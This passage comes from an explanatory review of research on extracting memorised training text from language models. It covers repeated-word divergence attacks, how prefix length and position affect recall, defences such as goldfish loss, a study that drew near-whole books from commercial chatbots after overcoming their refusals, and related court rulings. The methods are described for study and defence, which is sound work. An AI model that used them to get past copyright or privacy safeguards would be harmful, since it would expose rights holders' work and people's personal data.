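The mechanism explains why repetition disrupts a model's output, but Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear why the model then recites its training data. Their example of a leak, from the open model Pythia-12B, is a description of 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in the training data, so it isn't verbatim extraction.

Nasr and colleagues had suggested an explanation in 2023. Developers join many documents into one long training sequence with a special marker between them, and a model learns that the text before the marker doesn't help to predict the text after it. If a long run of one word has an effect like the marker's, the model would ignore the conversation and write as though it were starting a new web page. To test this, the team measured the queries in LLaMA 7B's last layer and found that, as a word repeated, they became very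 similar to the query for the opening marker. But LLaMA 7B didn't release training text when it stopped repeating the word, so starting afresh may be necessary for a leak but isn't enough to cause one.

Ko and colleagues looked for a signal in the model's uncertainty, which they measured as entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possible next token. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 10 bits when it considers 1,024 tokens equally likely. In Llama 2 70B, memorised text followed a sustained rise in entropy. Other derailed outputs sometimes showed a rise too, but it was usually smaller or shorter. That test is weak evidence on its own because 500 repetition prompts yielded only one verbatim passage. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, since the model produced verbatim text 22.2 percent of the time when given short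 inputs designed to keep entropy high, compared with 10.8 percent for random tokens.

The two explanations may describe the same event. At the start of a document, almost anything can come next. If the model happens to write the first words of a passage it has memorised, those words make the rest of the passage very likely. Opening tokens may also help the model recall memorised text. On this view, the amount released depends mostly on how much the model has memorised, which would help explain why ChatGPT released so much and LLaMA 7B so little. Nasr's team suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to confirm that.

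### Whether a larger window matters

The effect requires little context by current standards. In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the chance of another repeat fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent soon after the 250th repeat. Even the 4,000 repeats for Llama 3 would take up 0.4 percent of a million-token window.

The same experiment also controls for length. When the model repeated words of two or three tokens, the chance that it would keep repeating them stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repeats. Those outputs were longer than the ones that failed, so the number of tokens alone can't have caused the failure. An ordinary long document is even less like a run of one token, because its values differ and the blend of them never settles on a single value.

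Attackers don't need long prompts to extract training text either. Five-token snippets from Wikipedia made Llama 2 70B produce verbatim passages of training text 8.6 percent of the time, over 40 times the rate for prompts that repeat a word. Nasr and colleagues also retrained ChatGPT through OpenAI's customisation service, after which it released training text in more than 23 percent of attempts.

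A larger window could still help an attacker when a model withstands short runs. The Dropbox team repeated a two-token phrase 12,000 times, and those 24,000 tokens would not have fitted in the original GPT-4's window of about 8,000. The team used a version with a 32,000-token window and doesn't report whether a shorter run would have worked. If newer models need more repeats, as Llama 3 did compared with its predecessors, a million-token window has ample room for the extra tokens. A filter can reject exact repeats at any length, but mixtures of similar tokens are harder to recognise.

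## Where a memorised passage sits in the window and what comes before it

To extract a particular text from a model's weights, someone can supply its opening and let the model continue. Whether this works depends on how much of the text they supply, what comes before it in the prompt, and where the text sat in the context window during training.

### Longer prefixes recover more text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurement in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion weights, on passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extracted if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. The largest model succeeded for 33 percent of passages when given a 50-token prefix and 65 percent when given a 450-token prefix, a gain of about 10 points each time the prefix doubled.

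The researchers deliberately included many passages that recur often in the training data, so these percentages don't describe ordinary training text. They estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. Guessable text explains only a small part of the result. GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. But the researchers drew a separate sample for each prefix length, and text that recurs in identical 500-token blocks may be more formulaic than text that recurs in 100-token blocks. This could account for some of the rise.

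Carlini and colleagues suggested that services could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length, at least until stronger attacks appeared. Context windows have since become far longer, and a limit would help little anyway, because five-token snippets were enough to extract some passages from Llama 2 70B.

### Passages that start a training window

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models from scratch to control where each passage appeared in training. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and each read about 83 billion tokens. Educational web pages made up 98 percent of the text. The rest came from out-of-copyright books, which stood in for copyrighted ones. They cut the books into passages of 8,192 tokens, the size of the training window, and repeated some of them between 1 and 128 times, with 500 different passages at each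 level of repetition.

They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage. The table shows the longest error-free continuation of any passage, with the number of passages that reached that length in brackets.

| Times seen in training | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
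| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 repeats, the 8B model reproduced 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, for nearly half the passages. No model produced an exact 50-token copy of a passage it had seen fewer than eight times.

Longer prefixes didn't help when they started at the beginning of the passage. The two smaller models recalled most with a 50-token prefix and less as the prefix grew. The 8B model recalled about as much with any prefix length from 50 to 5,000 tokens.

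### How recall falls with the offset

Xu and colleagues next took the prefix from further into each passage. The offset is the number of tokens skipped at the start. The prompt left out these tokens, so the model had to continue from the middle of a passage without seeing its opening.

Recall fell sharply as the offset grew. In one example, the 1B model had seen a passage 128 times and reproduced it almost perfectly from the start. At an offset of 128 tokens, it got only the first few tokens right. At 2,048, it produced scattered fragments and then a loop of similar sentences. Looping could lower the score by itself, but it can't fully explain the drop, because another 1B model, trained only on book passages, no longer recited the original at large offsets even though its prose was still coherent.

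Longer prefixes improved recall at offsets above zero, but never to its level at the start of the passage. Model size made less difference than one might expect, since the 8B model did no better than the 3B model at offsets of 64 and 128.

The researchers suggest that models use the earliest tokens in the window as anchors for retrieving the rest, perhaps because those tokens act as attention sinks. To test whether the anchor was the special marker at the start of the window, they retrained the 1B model so that it couldn't attend to the marker. Recall from the start of a passage barely changed, so the passage's own opening words must be a sufficient cue.

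The offset effect is compatible with the earlier finding that longer prefixes extract more. Carlini and colleagues chose passages by their length and number of repeats, and developers usually pack several documents into each training window. Most of the study's prefixes therefore probably came from partway through a window, where Xu's team also found that longer prefixes help.

Xu's design may make the offset effect look stronger than it is in ordinary models. Each repeated passage filled a window exactly, so it always began at the start of the window. In ordinary training, copies of a passage can fall at different points in the window, and a model might learn to recall it from more varied cues.

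### The nearest words and the text before them

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of the earlier text a model needs for recall. They trained models to memorise strings of random letters, which can't be guessed from a knowledge of English. To test recall of a letter, they divided everything before it into a local prefix (the nearest tokens) and a global context (the rest). They kept the local prefix and replaced the global context with other random letters.

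After 30 rounds of training on a 1,024-token string that used all 26 letters, the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B needed a local prefix of fewer than about 50 to 100 tokens for nearly perfect recall. Halving or doubling the amount of text that replaced the global context had little effect. But recall dropped sharply when the researchers removed the global context entirely, and it also suffered when they filled that space with copies of a single letter. The model needed the correct tokens nearby and some text of a familiar kind, though not necessarily the original, before them.

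This suggests another explanation for the offset effect. When Xu's team started a prefix 128 tokens into a passage, nothing came before it in the prompt, although in training 128 tokens always had. Part of the drop in recall may have come from the lack of any preceding text, rather than the loss of the passage's particular opening. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose before the prefix would test this, but Xu and colleagues report no such experiment.

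Speicher's results have limits too. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens for every prediction, so one mistake couldn't cause later ones, as it can when a model writes freely. Older models such as GPT-2, which give each position in the window its own code instead of using rotary encoding, depended much more on a string's exact position.

Text after a missing passage can also help a model recall it if the model has learned to fill gaps, as some programming models have. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a test that divided 100 tokens of surrounding text between the two sides of the gap. Recall was best when all 100 came before the gap, and replacing the text before the gap reduced recall more than replacing the text after it.

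### A document placed before the prefix

In a retrieval-augmented system, other documents usually come before whatever the user types. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents make memorised text harder to extract in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* They used 50,000 random passages from a public collection of web pages and three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They gave each model a passage's prefix by itself, after a related document, or after an unrelated one. The documents came from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and a question-and-answer site.

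Satvaty and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 32 tokens exactly, using a method from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues' *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. This method catches passages that the model is likely to recite on some attempts even if its most likely answer is different. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was above about 1 in 9 million. Someone who generated six million continuations at that probability would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one exact copy, but would still have to recognise it among the others. The cutoff is therefore lenient, although it requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 61 percent on average.

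The next table shows the effect of a related document. The last three columns are calculated from the published totals and overlaps.

| Model | Prefix, tokens | Extractable alone | Extractable with document | Both | Only alone | Only with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 387 | 361 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
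| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 317 | 293 | 32 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 279 | 268 | 17 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

The length of the prefix affected extraction far more than the presence of a related document before it. For Llama 3, lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens raised the number of extractable passages nearly sixfold, to about 1.3 percent of the sample. With 128 tokens, at least 96 percent of the passages extractable from the prefix alone were still extractable after a related document, for every model.

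Satvaty and colleagues call the passages that stay extractable under all three conditions a robust core. Most of the others had probabilities close to the cutoff, so a small change could move them across it. The researchers conclude that context suppresses more passages than it exposes. The counts for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 support this with a 32-token prefix. With a 128-token prefix, the related document exposed more passages than it suppressed in both models, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

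An unrelated document is the closest this study comes to harmless filler. With a 128-token prefix, adding one changed the totals from 659 to 665 for Llama 3, from 582 to 580 for OLMo 2, and from 571 to 568 for Falcon. These results fit Speicher's finding that the exact text before the local prefix matters little. They also show that moving a prefix away from the start of the window at request time doesn't prevent recall, at least for web pages that may have appeared at many different positions in training.

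For some passages, the preceding text greatly changed the chance of exact reproduction. Given a 32-token prefix from the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 had about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of continuing the poem exactly. When the same prefix followed a document that included a discussion of words for people who love silence, the chance was about 1 in 6,700. A tester who had tried only the prefix on its own would have missed this passage.

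Another published example of a newly exposed passage, a forum post about a computer game that repeats the same few sentences, is not convincing. The 32 tokens that the model had to produce were already in the prefix, so it could have copied them without having memorised anything. The study has no equivalent of Carlini's GPT-2 comparison to show how many other passages a model could have completed without training on them.

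The main results also come from prompts in which the model continues the text. When the researchers put the prefix in a user's message and measured the passage as the assistant's reply, extraction fell much more than it did with any added document. Commercial chatbots normally use this second format, so the counts are a better guide to what the weights contain than to what a chatbot would recite.

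### Moving sensitive text deeper into training windows

If models recite best from the start of a training window, developers could try putting sensitive text later in it. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with excerpts from other books. The rest of each passage still appeared up to 256 times, but always after unrelated text.

The new arrangement nearly eliminated verbatim recall. After 256 repeats, the 8B model scored 18.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, close to the score of about 18 for unrelated book passages. With the original arrangement, it had scored 96.5 after 128 repeats. Longer prefixes and different offsets made no practical difference to the new arrangement's results.

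However, the model had learned a good deal about the displaced text. Its perplexity on those passages, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, fell from 82.2 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256. Satvaty's cutoff for extractable text corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65, so a typical displaced passage would be well above the cutoff and not count as extractable. Its low perplexity might still reveal that it was in the training data.

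The tests also omitted an obvious attack. The prompts apparently contained only the displaced text, although in training 4,000 tokens of other prose had always come before it. Given Speicher's results, an attacker might recover more of the secret, and so defeat the defence, by adding a few thousand tokens of unrelated prose before the prefix.

The rearrangement may also have drawbacks. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed, but perplexity on a Wikipedia-based test was about 19 percent higher for both the 1B and 8B models than in the original training runs. Developers would also have to identify sensitive passages in advance and control the position of every copy.

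### Goldfish loss

Another defence leaves gaps in what the model learns. Training normally adjusts a model to predict every token in a document. Goldfish loss, introduced by Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, ignores some of those predictions:

loss = −(G₁ log P₁ + G₂ log P₂ + … + G_L log P_L) / (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_L)

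P₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, P₂ the same for the second, and so on up to the document's length, L. Each G is 1 if training counts the token and 0 if training ignores it. The model still reads the ignored tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't directly trained to produce them. When it later tries to recite the document, it has to guess each ignored token, and a wrong guess usually makes the text that follows diverge from the original.

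The gaps must be in the same places whenever a passage recurs, because if they moved at random, the model would eventually be trained on every token. The method therefore decides whether to ignore a token using a fixed calculation on the few tokens before it, so identical text always has the same gaps.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9 percent, and so would recite 256 tokens without error 77 percent of the time. If every third token is missing from what the model memorised, and it guesses each missing token correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98 to 75 percent. Short passages can therefore remain exposed if the missing tokens are easy to guess, but a missing digit in a phone number would be much harder to guess.

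In an extreme test, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, it memorised 84 of them word for word. With goldfish loss, which left one token in four out of the loss calculation, it memorised none. In a separate test that left out the same share of tokens, 81 percent of the attempted recitations first went wrong exactly at an omitted token. Models trained this way learn from fewer tokens and may need longer training to catch up. An attacker can still detect whether a document was in the training data almost as well as with ordinary training.

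*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method worked on much larger models, with 70 and 405 billion weights. It reduced their exact recall to about the same level as for text they had not trained on in that experiment. Recall rose slightly as training of the larger model continued, probably because that model had already memorised some of the Wikipedia text before the experiment.

### The Apertus models

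Apertus, a pair of Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, used goldfish loss throughout their main training on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe a mild setting that ignored 2 percent of tokens and used the previous 50 to choose them. A stretch of 50 tokens has about a 36 percent chance of containing no ignored tokens, compared with about 1 in 24,000 for a stretch of 500. The setting is therefore better at protecting pages of a book from memorisation than a single sentence.

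The developers planted book passages in the training data, repeated them up to 128 times, and later prompted the models to continue them for 500 tokens. On average, the continuations scored no closer to the originals than unrelated text did. This held for every number of repeats and for prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. Always picking the most likely token often produced loops, so the developers also sampled more randomly, which made the text more varied but still didn't reproduce the originals.

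No version of Apertus was trained without goldfish loss, so its results alone can't show how much the method contributed. Xu and colleagues trained their own 8B model both ways. After 128 repeats, it scored above 95 on most passages with ordinary training and below 40 with goldfish loss at the same 2 percent setting. Apertus did even better, perhaps partly because its repeats were spread over far more training text.

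The remaining failures in Apertus involved famous works. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 70 or more, including texts by Keats and Shakespeare, the US Constitution and the Bible. Many copies of these works exist online with different line breaks or spacing. Even one changed token can change which tokens training ignores, so the model could learn from one copy what training ignored in another.

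Goldfish loss also seems to change the effect of offset. Among the 5 percent of planted passages that Apertus recalled best, recall varied only slightly as the offset rose to 2,048 tokens. The developers suggest that the gaps prevent the model from linking a long passage to its opening.

### Whether longer training windows leave less in the weights

A model has less need to store a fact in its weights if the fact appears earlier in its training window. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested whether models trained with longer windows therefore store less knowledge. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of long books and varied only the window length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

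The models' scores on questions with no supporting text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. When the researchers kept the long sequences but removed the distant context, both the rise and the fall disappeared. The extra information in the window must therefore have caused both, rather than the sequence length itself.

They also proved that a longer window can't increase the minimum amount of information the weights need for a given level of accuracy, because a model with a longer window can ignore the extra text and do whatever a model with a shorter one would do. But the proof shows only that a model could manage with less in its weights, not that training will produce such a model.

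Measurements during training are consistent with this. As the window grew, training adjusted the attention layers, which draw on the context, relatively more, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge, relatively less. Another experiment, with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights, varied how many relevant documents came with each training question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when later given the right documents, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by false ones.

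Longer training windows might leave less text in the weights for a model to recite, but they might also make the model better at using, and perhaps repeating, what is in its context. The study didn't measure either kind of leakage. A model could answer fewer factual questions and still recite a heavily repeated passage, as Xu's 8B model did after training with an 8,192-token window.

The comparison is also less direct because large models often learn most of their text in a short window, which developers extend near the end of training. Apertus, for example, was trained with a window of 4,096 tokens before developers extended it in stages to 65,536. If the offset effect holds in ordinary training, short windows might even create more places to start an extraction, because a book of 100,000 tokens fills about 25 windows of 4,096 tokens, each with its own opening.

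### Recall behind hundreds of thousands of tokens

Nobody appears to have tested whether a large commercial model recites memorised text as readily when hundreds of thousands of unrelated tokens come before the prefix. Satvaty's three models have windows of at most 8,192 tokens, and the longest prefixes in the Xu and Apertus tests were 5,000 tokens, so none of these experiments could have detected an effect at 300,000 tokens.

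The small-scale results give some reason to expect models to still recall memorised passages when a long text comes before the prefix. The prefix would come directly before the answer, so the model wouldn't have to search the distant text for it, and Speicher's models recalled strings from nearby tokens however much random text came earlier. But that random text was no more than about 2,000 tokens long, and chat training might make commercial models respond differently to a very long prompt.

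A direct test would use passages that the model already recites from a short prompt. Testers would put increasing amounts of unrelated text before the same prefix, check that none of it contained the passage, and compare the rates of exact copying. They should include short prefixes, since those were the most sensitive to context in Satvaty's study. If the service doesn't reveal token probabilities, they would have to generate many answers at each length. At 300,000 tokens per prompt, a few thousand attempts would require about a billion input tokens.

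## Whole books drawn from commercial models

Most tests of memorised text involve prompting a model for a passage of a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated requests could make a commercial model reproduce an entire book. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Claude produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

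### From an opening sentence to a book

The researchers split the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, into two parts. They gave the model the first part and asked it to continue. The model passed if its reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 percent of the withheld part. Gemini and Grok complied at once, but the researchers first had to overcome refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

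When a model passed, the researchers repeatedly asked it to continue until it refused, indicated that the book was over, returned an error or reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no more of the book's text after the opening.

The experiments covered eleven books under copyright in the United States and two that are not. Most came from a list of books that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less.

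As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. Every model failed to complete the novel's opening. This suggests that the models weren't just guessing the openings of the other books, but the researchers never went on to make the repeated requests with this novel.

### Why only long matches count

Exact matching is too strict for a whole book. If a model had a 95 percent chance of getting each 50-token stretch exactly right, it would get 20 stretches in a row right only 36 percent of the time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

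nv-recall = m / B

B is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of those words that the model reproduced in long matching spans. To find the spans, a program looks for runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by at most ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. In both rounds, it joins runs only if the gap between them is about the same length in the two texts.

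Suppose a 1,000-word story and a model's output share four runs of words. Two of them, of 60 and 70 words, are separated by one changed word. The other two, of 90 and 15 words, are far from any other run. The program joins the 60-word and 70-word runs into a span of 130 words, leaving out the changed word. It discards the 15-word run in the first round and the 90-word run in the second. The nv-recall is 130 / 1,000, or 13 percent, although 235 words matched.

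The program discards short runs because they can match by coincidence, especially when the model is writing about the same characters and events. A span of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over the 50 tokens that Nasr's team required in the 2023 ChatGPT study. The rule excludes text that only imitates the book. Grok continued the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* for 26,454 words, and none of them counted as copied. The rule also misses some real copying, such as 90-word passages or text that the model recites out of order.

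### Results for Harry Potter and other books

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | nv-recall | Longest matching span, words | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
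| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

A more detailed table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures of 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 percent. The difference, which the paper doesn't explain, doesn't change the overall result.

Even 4 percent of the novel is about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its low score partly reflects the refusal rather than how much it had memorised. When the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text.

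The researchers chose different settings for each model, so the scores aren't a ranking. They tuned Gemini's settings on this same novel and reported the best result. Other settings gave much lower scores. The $2.44 leaves out the cost of this tuning, and all the Gemini runs on the novel cost $171.26 in total.

Most books yielded far less. In the detailed table, 30 of the 38 runs on copyrighted books had an nv-recall of 10 percent or less. Six of the eight higher scores came from Claude, including 95.5 percent for George Orwell's *1984* and 70.2 percent for *The Hobbit*. Gemini and Grok each exceeded 10 percent for only one copyrighted book, the first Harry Potter. The eleventh book, *The Duchess War*, isn't among the 38 runs because all four models failed to complete its opening.

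Popularity alone doesn't explain how much of a book a model could reproduce. Claude reproduced 35.6 percent of the fourth Harry Potter novel but only 0.8 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. It reproduced over 94 percent of both *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, so these percentages don't measure how much Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would recite.

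### How much earlier text each request carried

Ahmed and colleagues describe each request as asking the model to continue from the opening and whatever it had already generated in the context. If every request included the whole conversation, the input would grow from almost nothing to the length of everything the model had written, so the average input would be about half of that final length. The next table compares this prediction with the average calculated from the published token counts for Harry Potter, assuming 1.4 tokens per word.

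| Model | Average input per request, tokens | Expected if each request carried everything |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60,400 | 55,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,200 | 53,000 |
| Grok 3 | 40,600 | 50,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11,800 | 3,000 |

Claude almost certainly received the whole conversation with each request. If it did, its 117,843 output tokens for Harry Potter would give an average input of about 58,900 tokens per request, which is within 3 percent of the actual average. The same calculation comes within 4 percent for ten of the twelve books that Claude continued. By the last request for Harry Potter, Claude's input therefore included nearly 118,000 tokens of its own earlier output.

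This also explains the high cost. If each of n requests adds r tokens to the conversation, the total input is about r × n² / 2. With 480 requests and about 246 new tokens per request, that is 28 million tokens, close to the published count of 29 million. Claude processed about 246 input tokens for every output token.

Gemini's average of 1,200 tokens is only about twice the length of its average reply. Its requests may have included only the most recent text, in which case Gemini reproduced three quarters of a novel with only two or three pages in its context at a time. But the paper doesn't say whether the count includes tokens that Google's servers read from a cache, so the requests may have been longer.

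The figures for the other two models are harder to use. Grok's large input suggests that its requests included much of the conversation, but the paper lists only 24,474 output tokens for a text of 72,078 words. Some of Grok's output must be missing from the count, so its true cost may be higher than $8.16. GPT-4.1's average input is larger than the entire text it produced, which suggests that the total includes something besides the final conversation.

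### What the long window contributed

None of the experiments varied only the amount of earlier text, so they can't show whether Claude needed the whole conversation or only the last passage.

A long history could help by showing the model which part of the book it has reached, which matters when similar sentences occur in different chapters. The history also contains hundreds of turns in which the model has already complied, and the model may continue that pattern. Finally, it keeps the book's opening in the context window, which may matter because of the offset effect that Xu's team found.

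But Claude's run on *The Hobbit* suggests that a model doesn't need most of the history. Claude wrote 250,700 tokens, more than its 200,000-token window could hold. The average request carried about 32,500 tokens, about a quarter of what the full history would have required. Claude still reproduced 70.2 percent of the book, including one span of 8,835 words. The researchers don't describe how they shortened the history, and they continued this run longer than the others because it was still yielding text, so it isn't a fair comparison with Harry Potter.

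The chapter-by-chapter test of GPT-4.1 supports the same conclusion. Each attempt started with one sentence from the chapter and included none of the earlier chapters, yet the method still uncovered text that the original run had missed. However, the researchers also gave the model another sentence of the real book with each new chapter, and they made more attempts.

To test whether a long window helps a model recite a book, a tester could choose many points in a book the model is known to recite and ask it to continue from each one. The tester would try each point three times, giving the model the last 1,000 tokens alone, the same tokens preceded by the book's earlier text, and the same tokens preceded by an equal amount of unrelated text. If the model continued the book equally well all three times, the long window would contribute nothing. If only the book's earlier text helped, the benefit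 would come from the content of that text and not its length.

The answer also affects who could use the method. If the last passage is enough, a model with a window of a few thousand tokens could recite a book just as well for a small fraction of the cost. If the whole history is necessary, reciting the first Harry Potter book takes about 118,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token window. *A Game of Thrones* has 292,416 words, or roughly 400,000 tokens, so only the newer million-token windows could hold all of it.

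### Near misses that exact matching leaves out

Hayes's method gives the probability that a model will continue a passage exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extended this to continuations that are almost exact:

risk = P(v₁) + P(v₂) + P(v₃) + …

Each v is a continuation that differs from the true text by at most a chosen number of edits, and P(v) is the probability that the model produces it after the prefix.

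In one example, the open model Llama 1 13B continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Its most likely continuation had a probability of 14.77 percent but differed slightly from the book. The exact text had a probability of 14.31 percent, and another close version had 6.71 percent. The model therefore had at least a 35.79 percent chance of reproducing the passage exactly or nearly exactly. A test that checked only the most likely continuation for an exact match would have recorded no memorisation.

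Close versions of a passage are difficult to list because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling avoids listing them but is slow. A tester needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak at least once if its probability is 1 percent per sample. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 samples.

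Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of beam search, which develops several continuations at once. At each step, the search extends each continuation with its most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the true text. This total is a lower bound, because any close versions the search missed would add to it. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In a test on another *Gatsby* passage, the lower bound was 89.4 percent of an estimate based on 10,000 samples.

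Cooper and colleagues found that 2.57 percent of Wikipedia passages were extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B when they counted near-verbatim matches, compared with 1.42 percent when they counted only exact matches. Exact matching therefore missed about 45 percent of the extractable passages. Some passages with no exact-match risk had a near-verbatim risk above 85 percent.

The method needs probabilities that the commercial services in Ahmed's study didn't provide, so it can't show how much those models would recite. It does show that a model with a low exact-match rate may still have memorised a good deal.

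### Combining prompts and models

Most studies test one prompt on one model, but an attacker can try several of each. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) argues that single tests therefore understate the risk. The paper counts a passage as extracted if at least one combination of prompt and model reproduces it.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They sampled 100,000 training passages and tried different prompt lengths, five model sizes and copies of the models saved at different stages of training. Using several saved copies raised the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of a single copy. Combining any two of the three kinds of variation extracted two to three times as much as the standard test.

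Longer prompts worked better on average, but some text that appeared after a short prompt did not appear after a prompt of 500 tokens. Adding random characters before a prompt lowered the overall success rate but revealed some passages that the prompt alone did not.

The effect was similar for personal details. The best single model reproduced 22.16 percent of the names, addresses and other details in the test. Together, the five model sizes reproduced 30.97 percent, and the saved copies reproduced 33.07 percent. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction, but combining attempts still extracted more than a single attempt did.

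The combined rate can't be lower than the best single rate, so some increase is expected. The size of the increase is still informative, because the same passages could have succeeded every time. A more serious limitation is that More and colleagues already knew the correct text. Anyone with a copy of a published book can check the output against it, but an attacker looking for an unknown phone number might get a different number from each model and have no way to tell which is real.

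Companies usually change their training data between models, so the gains from combining commercial models could be smaller or larger than those for Pythia. Still, Ahmed's main figures mostly come from one run per book and model, so they are better read as a lower bound on what a model had memorised, and others might extract more.

### How courts have treated extracted text

Courts have begun to consider whether a memorised work counts as a copy. In the United States, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not brought convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their work.

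GEMA, which collects licence fees for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that copyright law permits neither storing the lyrics in a model's weights nor reproducing them in its answers. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than users who enter simple prompts.

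OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on August 19, 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published an analysis of a second GEMA case.

In that case, decided on July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA entered prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and style, repeated each one between 4 and 176 times, and documented the outputs that most resembled the original music. Suno argued that GEMA had designed the prompts to produce infringing music. The court considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the results to Suno's training data and system design. Suno can still appeal.

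A close match chosen from up to 176 outputs is good evidence that a model can reproduce a song, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would receive a copy. More's argument about combined attempts applies here too, since each repeat raises the chance of finding a close match.

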